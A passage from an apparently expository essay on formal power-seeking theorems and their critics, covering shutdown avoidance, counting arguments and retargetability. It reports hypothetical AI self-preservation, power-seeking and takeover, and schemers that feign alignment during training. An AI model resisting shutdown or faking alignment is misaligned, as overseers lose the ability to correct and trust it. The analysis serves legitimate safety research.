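The shutdown result needs a discount rate near 1, and how near depends on the reward function. For example, a reward function on the robot's original map might assign −10 to one of the five states, 0 to another, and 1 to the remaining three. Its orbit has 20 members. At a discount rate of 0.9, the switch is better under nine of them, the hall is better under seven, and the two tie under four. The switch comes out ahead because crossing the hall brings a large penalty when the hall has the −10. By average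 reward, which ignores the penalty from a single crossing, the hall is better under eight members of the same orbit, the switch is better under two, and the two tie under ten. For any fixed discount rate below 1, a large enough penalty produces an orbit like this one.

Finally, the reward must depend on the state. Turner's exchanges with a critic showed that the theorems rely heavily on this condition.

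### What Turner and colleagues believed beyond the theorems

The theorems prove that, where their conditions hold, optimal policies tend to keep options open and very patient ones tend to avoid shutdown. They contain no separate concept of money, energy or influence. They also contain no second agent with interests of its own, so the claim that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense was an extrapolation, as Turner and colleagues wrote in 2020. The published paper concludes that seeking control will often involve resisting shutdown and "perhaps monopolizing resources".

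In his dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world. He also inferred that an agent would very probably resist correction, because most goals conflict with human ones. Both claims depend on assumptions about the physical world and about what an advanced system could do there, which the proofs don't supply.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, cautioning that their results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power. In the 2020 version, they add that the theorems do not indicate how hard it would be to avoid power-seeking by rewarding good behavior. The size of the majority in each orbit does not matter to designers who can reliably choose reward functions from the minority.

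### When states record history

The way a modeler describes states can create the tendency or remove it. Imagine a machine that has a screen and acts for ten turns. On the first turn, it either blanks the screen permanently or leaves it on. On each of the other nine turns, it presses 0 or 1. The digit appears if the screen is on; otherwise the press has no effect.

We can count outcomes in three ways, depending on what the machine's goal is about. The last column gives the share of goals in each orbit that favor leaving the screen on, assuming no two outcomes have equal value.

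| What the goal is about | Outcomes with the screen blank | Outcomes with the screen on | Share favoring "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 512 | 512/513 |
| The whole sequence of screens and button presses | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |

The machine and its buttons are the same in all three rows. In the last row, the sequence of presses after the screen goes blank still counts as part of the outcome, so blanking the screen leaves as many outcomes open as keeping it on. We can swap the two groups of outcomes in either direction, and neither has a majority.

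Turner made a similar comparison for an agent that flips pixels in a webcam image. He found that the tendency to avoid "death" is very strong when goals are about histories of observations, more moderate when rewards are on states, and absent when goals are about histories of actions and observations. In the last case, he wrote, optimal behavior would tend to look like random twitching.

The same effect underlies a critic's objection to the theorems. The critic thought it absurd that instrumental convergence could disappear when an environment gains a log of every action the agent has taken, even though the log affects nothing else. Such a log can be added to any environment in which the theorems predict shutdown avoidance. With the log, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and if every state offers the same number of actions, the map becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere.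 With independent and identically distributed rewards, POWER is then the same in every state, and most goals no longer favor avoiding shutdown.

The critic also argued that the real world may already contain such a log. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present is enough to reconstruct the past. Any model that records the position of every atom would then have the same tree-like structure.

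Turner accepted the mathematics but denied that it was a problem. A goal that can refer to the log can reward any sequence of actions, so most such goals favor no particular kind of behavior. The enlarged model still includes the original goals, which are unusual because they ignore the log, and an agent pursuing them avoids shutdown just as before.

He also thought the log was unlike an ordinary record, because it would have to keep recording the agent's actions after they had stopped affecting the world. A security camera in the room would stop registering the agent's choices once the agent was destroyed. The critic replied that we could imagine a robot sealed in a box, whose choices still leave traces but affect nothing outside. For most purposes that robot might as well be dead, but the number of its possible histories keeps growing.

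Earlier in the exchange, Turner and the critic discussed a sales chatbot whose messages appear in the world whatever happens to the computer running it. The critic pointed out that a chatbot rewarded for customers' payments might do best by manipulating people and taking control of computers. Turner answered that this was a claim about one goal. If nothing can stop the agent from producing its next message, and every sequence of messages leads to a different state, most goals give it no reason to prefer one kind of message to another.

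By "instrumental convergence", Turner meant a tendency across most reward functions that the model can express, while the critic meant a tendency across the goals that an AI system might plausibly have, with more weight on those that are simple to describe. Turner's position is consistent, and he said openly that the choice of states and actions determines which goals a model can express. But this means that to establish premise 2, we have to decide which differences between situations could matter to the agent's goals, as well as examine the environment.

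Reversible physics does not by itself remove the tendency for goals about histories of observations, because an agent that sees only part of the world can't reconstruct everything from what it sees. The webcam agent, for instance, sees the same sequence of images after its "death" whatever it does. People who want coffee or a clean room also do not usually care about the exact sequence of motor commands that produced it. If AI systems have goals of this kind, it is appropriate to leave the log out of the description, but that is an assumption about their goals, not about the environment.

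## From most possible goals to the goals a system is likely to have

Premise 3 is that the goals real AI systems get are like most possible goals. The theorems give a count of reward functions, which we can turn into a probability only if we know how likely each reward function is. In the table of six shuffles, four favored the hall and two favored the switch. If a designer picks one of the six by rolling a die, the robot walks to the hall with probability 2/3. But a designer who wants a robot that switches itself off might pick each of the two shuffles that favor the switch with probability 45 percent, and each of the other four with probability 2.5 percent. The robot then walks to the hall with probability 1/10, although the orbit is the same.

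Turner and colleagues did not claim otherwise. Their definition of "most" doesn't require the members of an orbit to be equally likely.

The usual defense is that if we know nothing about where a reward function came from, we have no reason to think one shuffle more likely than another, so we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor the hall. Tarsney makes this assumption explicit by using a symmetric probability distribution to represent an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals. Under this distribution, any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any shuffle of it. Every member of an orbit then has the same probability, so the theorems imply that the hall is at least as likely to be optimal as the switch.

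But we know something about how people design and train AI systems, and critics of premise 3 argue that this knowledge matters much more than the count of possible goals.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Even an agent with unknown goals might find power useful without seeking much of it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims:

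- Goal Realization: certain means would improve the chances of success for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The forecast of an AI catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

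Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) likewise distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Gallow might benefit from being a billionaire, but is still unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the risk of failure. And if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

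The theorems improve on informal versions of the thesis because they concern which actions are optimal after counting every cost in the model. They therefore describe what an ideal agent would pursue, not just what it would find useful. They don't measure how far the agent would go to gain power.

In Tarsney's framework, whether an agent seeks power depends on how much it values the gain, how risky the attempt is, and how much it minds any harm involved. Suppose an agent values its present position at 0.7 and a more powerful one at 0.75, and trying for the second carries a risk *p* of an outcome it values at 0. It will try if (1 − *p*) × 0.75 is greater than 0.7, so it accepts a risk of up to about 6.7 percent. If gaining the position also means harming people, and the agent counts that harm as a loss of 0.1, it will not try even with no risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same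 point about nation-states, arguing that a state that seeks power need not obliterate every competitor, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

A defender can reply that these examples work because people already have scruples. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is natural to suppose that the agent is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. We can expect scruples only if we know something about how the agent was made.

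An agent's goals can also differ from ours without leading to catastrophe. As Thorstad notes, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about some kinds of human disempowerment, or value something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm. Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. He reports, for example, that an agent rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. But he says no known example comes close to the degree of error that a catastrophe would require, and many involve very simple systems.

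### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, not the disempowerment of humanity that people fear. If an AI system already has a goal that would disempower humanity, shutdown avoidance matters a great deal, because people may be unable to turn the system off. But shutdown avoidance gives us no reason to think that a system has such a goal, since the system might equally stay on to benefit humanity or save the whales.

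One could try to fill the gap by arguing that a system can best keep its options open by taking as many resources as possible, including those that people could use to interfere. Thorstad draws two replies from Gallow. First, disempowering people might close off options by leaving the system fewer agents to interact with. Second, a bias toward preserving options is not the same as a bias toward making them as secure as possible.

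The best reply assumes a patient agent. Suppose people will eventually switch the agent off unless it permanently disables them, which would lose it only a finite amount of reward. If the agent maximizes long-run average reward, this loss doesn't affect its choice, and it disables them whenever the future this makes possible has a higher average reward than being off.

This reply is sound, but it assumes that the agent has no gentler way to stay on, such as moving out of reach. It also fails for any goal that gives enough weight to people's control over their own lives, because losing that control would last forever and lower the average, unlike a finite loss. So the danger depends on how likely the agent's goal is to give people little weight, which the theorems don't address.

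### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges how the theorems count reward functions. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, an agent can shut down or enter one of two small rooms, and most reward functions favor entering a room over shutting down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

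If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in each room, so Dreamland is now the better choice under most reward functions. We can make the same change to the robot example by replacing Off with 98 dream states and keeping the library and the garden. If the robot is very patient and no two resting places have equal rewards, then in 98 percent of the shuffles the best place to rest is a dream state.

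Thorstad sees a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remedy shutdown avoidance simply by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but it gives up the assumption behind the original count. If an agent may treat a thousand states as one, we can learn little from a diagram that shows shutdown as a single state.

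The second answer is right because most goals that worry people concern the world outside the machine. An agent that wants coffee made or paperclips produced has no reason to care which sheep it is counting, so it values Dreamland the same as being off. But the futures in which it stays on differ in how much coffee or how many paperclips there are. Dreamland would also be a poor remedy, because it would attract only agents that care which dream they have.

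But, as with the log of actions, this defense depends on an assumption about what AI systems will care about, and Thorstad says the argument needs such an assumption. Without it, the count means little, because adding states is easy. For example, a counter with 300 binary digits has about 10^90 settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Whether an agent could easily have had other goals

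Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about what a particular agent will do by counting shuffles. He imagines an agent that scores shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it prefers to shut down. If we swap the 3 with another state's score, we may get an agent that prefers to stay on, but the original agent still acts on its own values.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the critique, considers how the count might still matter. Perhaps the agent would have learned one of the shuffled reward functions if its designers or training environment had been slightly different, as they easily could have been. That would support a forecast about a large group of trained systems, but it requires evidence that such changes could produce shuffled goals.

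Thorstad doubts that they could, and uses himself as a comparison. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values describes someone who finds robbery mildly good and helping terrible, but it is implausible that he could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder, valued at −150 and −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. Listing more crimes would raise that fraction as close to 1 as we liked, but it would not make Thorstad more likely to commit one.

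This shows that a large majority of shuffles alone is not a reason to expect bad behavior. It gives us less reason to be confident about AI systems, because we have long experience of how upbringing shapes human values and much less of how training shapes the goals of systems more capable than people.

As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. So the model could recognize the moral objection, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act with real power.

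The theorems can also matter if premise 3 is only possibly true. Suppose we are 90 percent confident that training will give a system goals that lead it to accept shutdown, and we treat its goals as random in the remaining cases. In the textbook grid, a patient agent avoids shutdown for 10/11 of random goals, so the overall chance that the system avoids shutdown is 0.1 × 10/11, or about 9 percent. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But only the 10/11 comes from the theorem, and the 10 percent has to come from an argument about how hard it is to give AI systems the goals we intend.

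### What follows if desires are random

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random, and asks how much we could then predict. In his model, a desire is a function that gives a number to each way the world might turn out. He draws the numbers independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average.

He starts with one-off decisions, in which the agent chooses only once. If two acts have different expected consequences, random desires are exactly as likely to favor one as the other. An agent choosing between shutdown and survival is therefore equally likely to choose either, if it can't influence what happens after that choice.

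A bias appears when there are more than two acts. Suppose one act leads to a single outcome for sure, each of two others leads to an even gamble between two outcomes, and all five outcomes are different. If we draw the agent's desires from the same normal distribution, it chooses the sure outcome about 37 percent of the time and each gamble about 32 percent of the time. The average of two random values tends to be closer to the middle than a single value, so a gamble is less often the best option and less often the worst. Gallow describes this as a bias toward choices that leave less up to chance.

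He also finds a bias toward acts that offer more choices later. For example, the patient robot prefers the hall to the switch for two-thirds of randomly chosen desires.

The remaining bias is toward preserving one's present desires, as Bostrom predicted. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

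These are weak forms of convergence. Gallow counts an act as convergent if an agent choosing among *n* acts has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it, so with three acts, a 37 percent chance is enough. He concludes that if an agent's desires are random, we should not think it more likely than not that the agent will make choices that help it survive, improve its cognition, develop new technology or acquire resources. He thinks the biases he finds give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

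But the bias toward later choices can be large. With ten resting places beyond the hall instead of two, the robot would prefer the hall under 10/11 of random desires. So whether Gallow's result is reassuring depends on which decisions an AI system would face. He acknowledges that some of his results depend on this, and that he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions.

His independence assumption is also unrealistic, as the example of the spoon in the kitchen showed. If the ten resting places were five pairs of near-duplicates, the figure would fall from 10/11 to roughly 5/6.

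### When power predicts behavior

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. He compares positions in four ways and asks which position an agent with random goals would choose, assuming it maximizes expected value and breaks ties at random.

| How position A compares with position B | What an agent with random goals does |
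|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | Is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers every lottery in a shuffled copy of B's range, and others | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| A extends a shuffled copy of B's range in every direction | Is more likely to choose A |

The third row is close to Turner and colleagues' result and has the same weak conclusion. The second row is much stronger, and could describe an agent that gains more of an all-purpose resource, such as money or computing power, and so can better achieve whatever it wants. Tarsney argues that survival usually fits one of the first two rows, because an agent that survives could still do nothing and get roughly what it would have got by dying.

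Few real choices fit the table, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. One version of his example has ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

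An agent that values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 prefers the first position, because it gets 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and only 11/12 from boosting a good one. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. When we don't know which outcomes an agent likes, we therefore need to know how many it finds acceptable to predict which position it prefers.

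The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good, so Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power. In a world like today's, even the most powerful individuals can't hope to gain it, and pursuing power carries great risks.

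Even then, the agent has to compare the attempt to gain absolute power with what it already expects. If it values absolute power at 1, failure at 0 and its present prospects at 0.3, it will make the attempt when the chance of success is above 30 percent. If it values its present prospects at 0.95, it needs a chance above 95 percent. An agent that is content with how people are running things therefore has little reason to try. Tarsney does not argue that actual AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. He allows that they might predictably be averse to seeking power, or be well enough aligned with human values to use it harmlessly.

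### The dispute over counting arguments

In 2024, a related dispute began over neural networks. Joseph Carlsmith had written a report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. One of his arguments was that many different goals would lead a system to scheme and so earn high reward in training, whereas a system that doesn't scheme would need fairly specific goals to earn it. Because more of the goals that earn high reward lead to scheming, he argued, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

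Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Of the functions that fit a network's training examples, many more fail on everything else than capture the real pattern, so by the same reasoning networks should never learn anything general. Their example is a network trained on 992 problems to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the training problems is 19,999 to the power 99,999,008. Almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet the network learned to add.

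Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded failure on new examples, and found networks that were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on other data. These networks often had parameter values close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training is therefore much more likely to find some of the available functions than others, and counting functions doesn't account for this.

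Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made counting arguments himself, answered that they were meant to count the ways of implementing a function, such as programs or settings of a network's parameters, rather than functions themselves. Simple functions have many more implementations than complex ones. If a function needs a program of *k* binary digits and programs are *L* digits long, the remaining *L* − *k* digits can be anything, so at least 2^(*L* − *k*) programs implement that function. A function that needs 20 fewer digits gets about a million times as many. This kind of count predicts that networks will find simple patterns rather than memorize, so the parody does not apply to it.

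The reply shows that an argument of this form can work, but the conclusion about goals remains unsupported until someone does the new count. Hubinger accepted that nobody understood the parameters of neural networks well enough to do that count effectively. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't justify a figure that low, so the figure has to rest on their other claims, such as that networks favor functions whose output changes little when the input changes. Learning to add new numbers correctly is also quite different from keeping the intended goal in a situation unlike any in training.

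### What a justified weighting would require

The same problem affects orbits. Suppose a kitchen has a million possible states, half of them clean, and a reward function gives 1 to each clean state and 0 to the rest. This function can be described briefly as "reward clean kitchens", but shuffling its rewards among the states usually produces an arbitrary list of half a million states, which takes nearly a million binary digits to write down. If training or human designers favor goals that are simple to describe, almost every member of this orbit has a negligible chance of being chosen.

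If training favors simple goals, the resulting goals may still favor staying on, as Omohundro argued of almost any simple goal. But "be switched off" is also simple, and to compare the two kinds we would have to examine the simple goals themselves. We would also need to define simplicity. Carlsmith complains that discussions of the subject are often vague about what simplicity means and how training selects for it. Hubinger measures it by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm, which may not match how easily a neural network learns a goal.

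*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the choice of weighting to an old puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. He considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked how likely a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random. It is 1/2 if we choose a random radius and a random point on it, then draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. It is 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. So "a random chord" has no definite meaning until we specify how to choose it.

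A commenter objected that friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any reasonable weighting, unless we built them in. The post's author replied that only a vanishingly small share of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The author agreed that counts provide some evidence, but thought we should give them less weight the less they reflect how people train AI systems.

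We can say how uneven the weighting has to be before a count stops supporting a forecast. Suppose a very patient agent can end up in Off or in any of *n* other resting places, and that one place always has the highest reward. Each reward function that favors Off has *n* partners, which we get by swapping Off's reward with that of each other place in turn. Let *c* be the largest factor by which a reward function that favors Off is more probable than any of its partners. The matching argument then gives

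probability of avoiding Off ≥ *n* / (*n* + *c*).

If all shuffles are equally likely, *c* is 1, and the grid's ten alternatives give 10/11 as before. For the designer at the start of this section, *n* is 2 and *c* is 0.45 / 0.025 = 18, which gives 1/10. If *n* is a million, the agent is almost certain to avoid shutdown even with a thousandfold preference for goals that accept it. But if goals are weighted by simplicity, each binary digit saved in a goal's description can double its weight, so *c* can be far larger than a million and the bound can guarantee almost nothing.

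Justifying premise 3 would therefore require estimates of both *n* and *c*. To estimate *n*, one would have to decide which differences between futures matter for the system's goals. To estimate *c*, one would have to find out how strongly design and training favor some goals over others. Experiments can help estimate *c*. In one that came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, an agent was trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, but putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this.

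That agent could not take its training into account when planning. Another participant in the discussion argued that a system able to do so might give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so that it could pursue that goal later. We could then learn little about *c* from its good behavior.

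## Retargetability: extending the results beyond optimal policies

Premise 4 is that trained systems choose in a way the theorems cover. The 2021 theorems cover only optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli found that the proofs do not need optimality. In the matching argument, swapping two rewards turned a goal that favored the switch into one that favored the hall. The argument works for any robot whose choice moves from the switch to the hall when the rewards are swapped, even if the robot chooses badly. Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability, meaning that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect a decision procedure from one outcome to another.

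### A satisficer choosing fruit

Turner's example is a robot that can take a cherry, an apple or a banana. Its utility function gives the three fruits the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The robot is a satisficer, meaning it picks at random among all the options whose value reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 3, the robot is equally likely to take the fruit worth 10 or the fruit worth 5.

There are six ways to assign the values, two for each value of the cherry:

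| Value of the cherry | Chance of taking the cherry | Chance of taking the apple or banana |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the six shuffles favor the apple and banana together, four are ties, and none favors the cherry. Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the shuffles strictly favor the larger set, but the correct figure is one-third. Their theorem still holds because it requires only that at least twice as many shuffles favor the pair as favor the cherry.

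The number of shuffles that favor the pair depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 7, only the best fruit qualifies, so the satisficer behaves like a maximizer. Four shuffles then favor the pair and two favor the cherry. At a threshold of 0, every fruit qualifies, and all six shuffles favor the pair. Averaged over the six shuffles, the satisficer's chance of taking the cherry is 1/3 at all three thresholds.

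This bears on a natural proposal for making AI safer by having it aim for a good enough result instead of the best one. For example, an AI system might choose at random among the plans that yield at least 100 paperclips. Turner worries that most of those plans may begin by gaining a lot of power, in which case the system would usually choose one that does.

### The formal definition

Let θ be the parameter that we can change, and let p(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome in the set X. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. In the intended applications, B contains outcomes that an agent can bring about only by gaining power or staying on. The procedure is *n*-retargetable from A to B if there are *n* shuffles, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet three conditions for every θ in an orbit with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ):

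- Each shuffle reverses the preference, so that p(B | φᵢθ) > p(A | φᵢθ).
- Each shuffled parameter φᵢθ is among the parameters under consideration.
- Two different shuffles never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

Suppose *k* members of an orbit favor A. Each of the *n* shuffles turns them into *k* different members that favor B, and no two shuffles produce the same member, so at least *n* × *k* members favor B. Leaving ties aside, the odds that a member of the orbit favors B over A are therefore at least *n* to 1.

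The 2021 definition of "most" is the case where *n* is 1. The results for larger values of *n* confirm the earlier conjecture that more options mean a larger majority. If going right offers Pac-Man 500 copies of what going left offers, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

To find the *n* shuffles, Turner and Tadepalli look for *n* copies of A inside B. Each copy needs a swap that turns A into that part of B, leaves the other copies alone, and does not change which options are available overall. The apple and banana contain two copies of the cherry, because we can swap the cherry with either one. Only whole copies count, so if A has two options and B has three, the theorem guarantees odds of only 1 to 1, although they conjecture that 3 to 2 is correct in cases like this.

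Having more options is not enough if the larger set does not contain a copy of the smaller one. Suppose the robot can take the cherry for certain or choose one of two gambles. One gamble gives a 70 percent chance of the apple and a 30 percent chance of the banana, and the other reverses those odds. No swap of fruits turns the certain option into a gamble. If the fruits are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, a maximizer takes the cherry whenever it is worth 10 or 9, because the better gamble is then worth at most 7. This happens in four of the six shuffles.

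### Rules that use only expected utility

Turner and Tadepalli prove the *n*-to-1 result for a range of decision rules. The table applies several of them to the fruit.

| Rule | Chance of the cherry when it is worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer: takes the best option | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimizer: takes the worst option | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational: chooses with probability proportional to e^(value) | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
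| Best of two: draws twice at random and keeps the better option | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Quantilizer: draws at random from the top half | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1 because these rules treat a cherry worth 10 the same as an apple worth 10. This is also why any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options is retargetable. Suppose that under some utility function the cherry is more likely than the apple and banana together, so its chance is above 1/2. If we swap the values of the cherry and the apple, the rule gets the same numbers with the labels exchanged, so the apple now has the chance the cherry had. Swapping the cherry with the banana likewise gives the banana a chance above 1/2. The two swaps produce different utility functions, since two fruits can't both have a chance above 1/2. Each utility function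 that makes the cherry more likely than the pair therefore has two counterparts that make the pair more likely than the cherry.

The proof does not assume that the decision rule is sensible. It covers an agent that picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to some arbitrary number, and one that tosses a coin to decide whether to satisfice or choose Boltzmann-rationally. Turner concluded that no clever rule based on expected utility avoids the tendency. Making an agent optimize less hard therefore does not remove the tendency by itself, at least where the larger set has the required copies. A rule that always takes the cherry does avoid it, because changing the values does not change what the rule selects.

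A quantilizer draws from the best part of a base distribution over plans. The proof for quantilizers assumes a uniform base, in which every plan is equally likely, but the main reason to build a quantilizer is to use a base that favors ordinary plans, such as those a person might choose. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to any base that makes every option in B at least as likely as any option in A. A cautious designer, however, would choose a base that makes the options in A more likely than those in B.

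Turner pointed out that even a cautious base may not be enough. Suppose that 98 percent of the plans in the base achieve nothing, 0.5 percent are useful and safe, and 1.5 percent are useful because they gain power. Drawing one plan is fairly safe. But if users keep drawing until they get a useful plan, 75 percent of the plans they keep will gain power.

Tarsney objects that the power-seeking theorems, including those of 2022, rely on specific assumptions about goals, in particular that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards or has been trained to do so. This criticism fits the 2021 theorems better than the 2022 ones, in which utilities can attach to any kind of outcome and the agent need not maximize anything. Tarsney's other objection, that the theorems assume a lot about the agent's decision situation, applies to both papers, since both need a larger set of options that contains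 copies of a smaller one.

### Choosing outcomes and choosing actions

All these rules choose among outcomes, and the model assumes the agent can bring about the outcome it chooses, which is much of what makes an agent competent. Suppose an agent must make ten correct moves in a row to get out of a maze, with four moves to choose from each time, and any mistake leads to the same game-over screen. Beyond the maze are 99 other endings. An agent that picks one of the 100 endings at random and then carries out the moves that lead to it leaves the maze 99 percent of the time. An agent that picks each move at random leaves it about once in a million games.

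Turner illustrated this point with Pac-Man. A player who makes random moves soon runs into a ghost, while a player who picks a random ending and steers toward it will probably have to survive the first level. If most goals require the same few preparatory steps, random behavior will rarely complete them.

The results also depend on whether the parameter redirects the choice of actions or of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli describe a game in which the player has five possible first moves and dies unless the first move is down. If the parameter assigns a value to each move and the player makes the highest-valued one, at least four times as many shuffles of these values favor one of the other four moves as favor going down, so the player tends to die. If the parameter assigns values to final outcomes instead, most shuffles favor going down, because most outcomes require the player to be alive.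 Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less concerning than over outcomes, but also as less useful in practice.

A planner with limited knowledge falls between these cases, since it may know how to bring about only some of the physically possible outcomes. Turner argues that the theorems still apply to it if the power-seeking plans it knows contain copies of the other plans it knows. A robot that knows the way to the library but doesn't know the garden exists has only one alternative to its off switch, so *n* falls from 2 to 1.

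### Training as a decision procedure

A training process can also be retargetable. It takes a reward function and produces a policy, with some randomness from the network's initial parameters and the actions tried during training. We can let p(X | R) be the probability that training with reward function R produces a policy that ends up in X. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, not of the power-seeking policies it may produce. As in the 2021 theorems, the result is a count of reward functions, so a forecast about a particular system still needs premise 3.

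Turner stated a sufficient condition in 2021. Suppose that B contains *n* separate copies of A, called B₁ to Bₙ, and that every trained policy ends up in either A or B. Take a collection of reward functions that includes every shuffle of its members. The condition is that for each reward function R in the collection, and for each swap φᵢ that turns A into the copy Bᵢ,

p(A | R) ≤ p(Bᵢ | φᵢR).

In other words, after we move the rewards from A to one of its copies, training must be at least as likely to reach the copy as it previously was to reach A. If this holds, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many reward functions make training favor B as make it favor A. For example, suppose that 70 percent of training runs with a reward for taking the cherry produce a policy that takes it. Then a reward for the apple must lead to the apple in at least 70 percent of runs, and likewise for the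 banana. If some policies end up in neither A nor B, the result for *n* greater than 1 also requires that a swap involving one copy does not make training less likely to reach the others.

The condition requires that changing the reward redirects the trained policy's behavior, but the policy need not be optimal or pursue reward. Because the condition is an inequality, it allows training to be biased toward the larger set but not against it.

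Retargetability is in some ways easier to meet than the conditions of the 2021 theorems. For example, if an agent only ever trains on the first 50 steps of a task, an asymmetry that appears later can't affect what it learns. Turner suspected that very rare events, such as a door jamming, would make no practical difference either.

Turner worked through one small case exactly. An agent chooses once per round between candy, chocolate and a hug, and one of the three gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. The agent learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action and updates it after each try. All the estimates start at −100. In each round the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it tries one of the others. After 100 rounds, the chance that it has never tried the rewarded action is

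2/3 × (1 − ε/2)^99.

The 2/3 is the chance that the first try is wrong, and the rest is the chance that the next 99 rounds all miss the right action. With ε at 0.1, the result is about 0.4 percent, so the agent learns to take the rewarded action more than 99 percent of the time, whichever action that is. Two of the three possible reward functions train it to take candy or chocolate and one trains it to take the hug, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of candy or chocolate.

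Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for a learner with five options and 100 trials, comparing one option with the other four. The learner settles on the best option with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, where ε is its exploration rate. This bound is 92 percent if ε is 0.1 but only 22 percent if ε is 0.01, so their argument requires the learner to explore enough.

A change to the first example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose there are a trillion actions. Two lead to chocolate, and the rest are split evenly between candy and the hug. In 100 random tries, the agent has about a one in five billion chance of finding chocolate. Moving the reward from the hug to chocolate then does not lead the agent to chocolate, so the condition fails for that swap. With unlimited training, which no real agent gets, the agent would eventually find an optimal policy and the 2021 theorems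 would apply.

### Montezuma's Revenge

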